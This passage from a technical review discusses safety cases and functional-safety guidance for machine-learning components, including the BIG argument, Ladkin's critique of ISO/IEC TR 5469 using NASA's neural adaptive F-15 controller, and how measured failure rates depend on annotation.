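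Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, outline a possible safety case for the whole system. One module is an AMLAS argument about the learned component. Another covers the surrounding system, including redundancy, monitoring and human control, and another weighs safety against other ethical concerns such as privacy and fairness. This answers Adelard's objection only if the surrounding system can cope with the component's errors, so the component's module must still state how large and frequent those errors are.

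Habli and colleagues also acknowledge that industries have adopted safety cases because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they make systems safer. A safety case can also become mere paperwork, as a review found after the loss of a British military aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006.

### Guidance that assumes one architecture

*Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) examines ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on functional safety and AI. The report describes AI as often combining a model, which holds knowledge, with an algorithm, which uses the model to produce an output such as a prediction. Engineers can often treat the algorithm like conventional software under the established functional-safety standard, IEC 61508, so the new difficulties are mainly in the model.

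Ladkin shows that this division doesn't fit adaptive control, one of the earliest uses of neural networks in safety-critical systems. NASA modified an F-15 fighter so that a neural network could help the pilot fly normally after the aircraft lost some control surfaces. In such a system, the network is part of the controller and its output becomes commands to the aircraft. The system has no separate conventional algorithm that merely uses the network's output, so engineers can't apply IEC 61508 to one part and concentrate on the other. Ladkin concludes that the guidance doesn't address the safety of adaptive controllers.

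The criticism barely affects the arguments for a pedestrian detector, because the network outputs its detections and conventional software determines whether to brake, which is close to the division in the guidance. Ladkin also grants that the division suits some other systems and that a prediction is only one example of an output. For an adaptive controller, engineers can place a safety function between the controller and the actuators, for instance to block commands outside a safe range, and focus the safety argument mainly on that function. SimLingo, the complete driving model, raises the same difficulty as NASA's controller and can be addressed in a similar way.

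Ladkin proposes judging a model by three properties. It is precise if the questions put to it have definite answers in the real world, accurate if it gives those answers, and traceable if it can produce the reasoning behind them. Neural networks usually deal with questions without definite answers, which affects how much a measured failure rate means. Two annotators who disagree about whether a child on a scooter is a pedestrian would count different numbers of failures for the same detector. They would agree more often about whether something solid is in the lane, so a failure rate for that question would be easier to reproduce.
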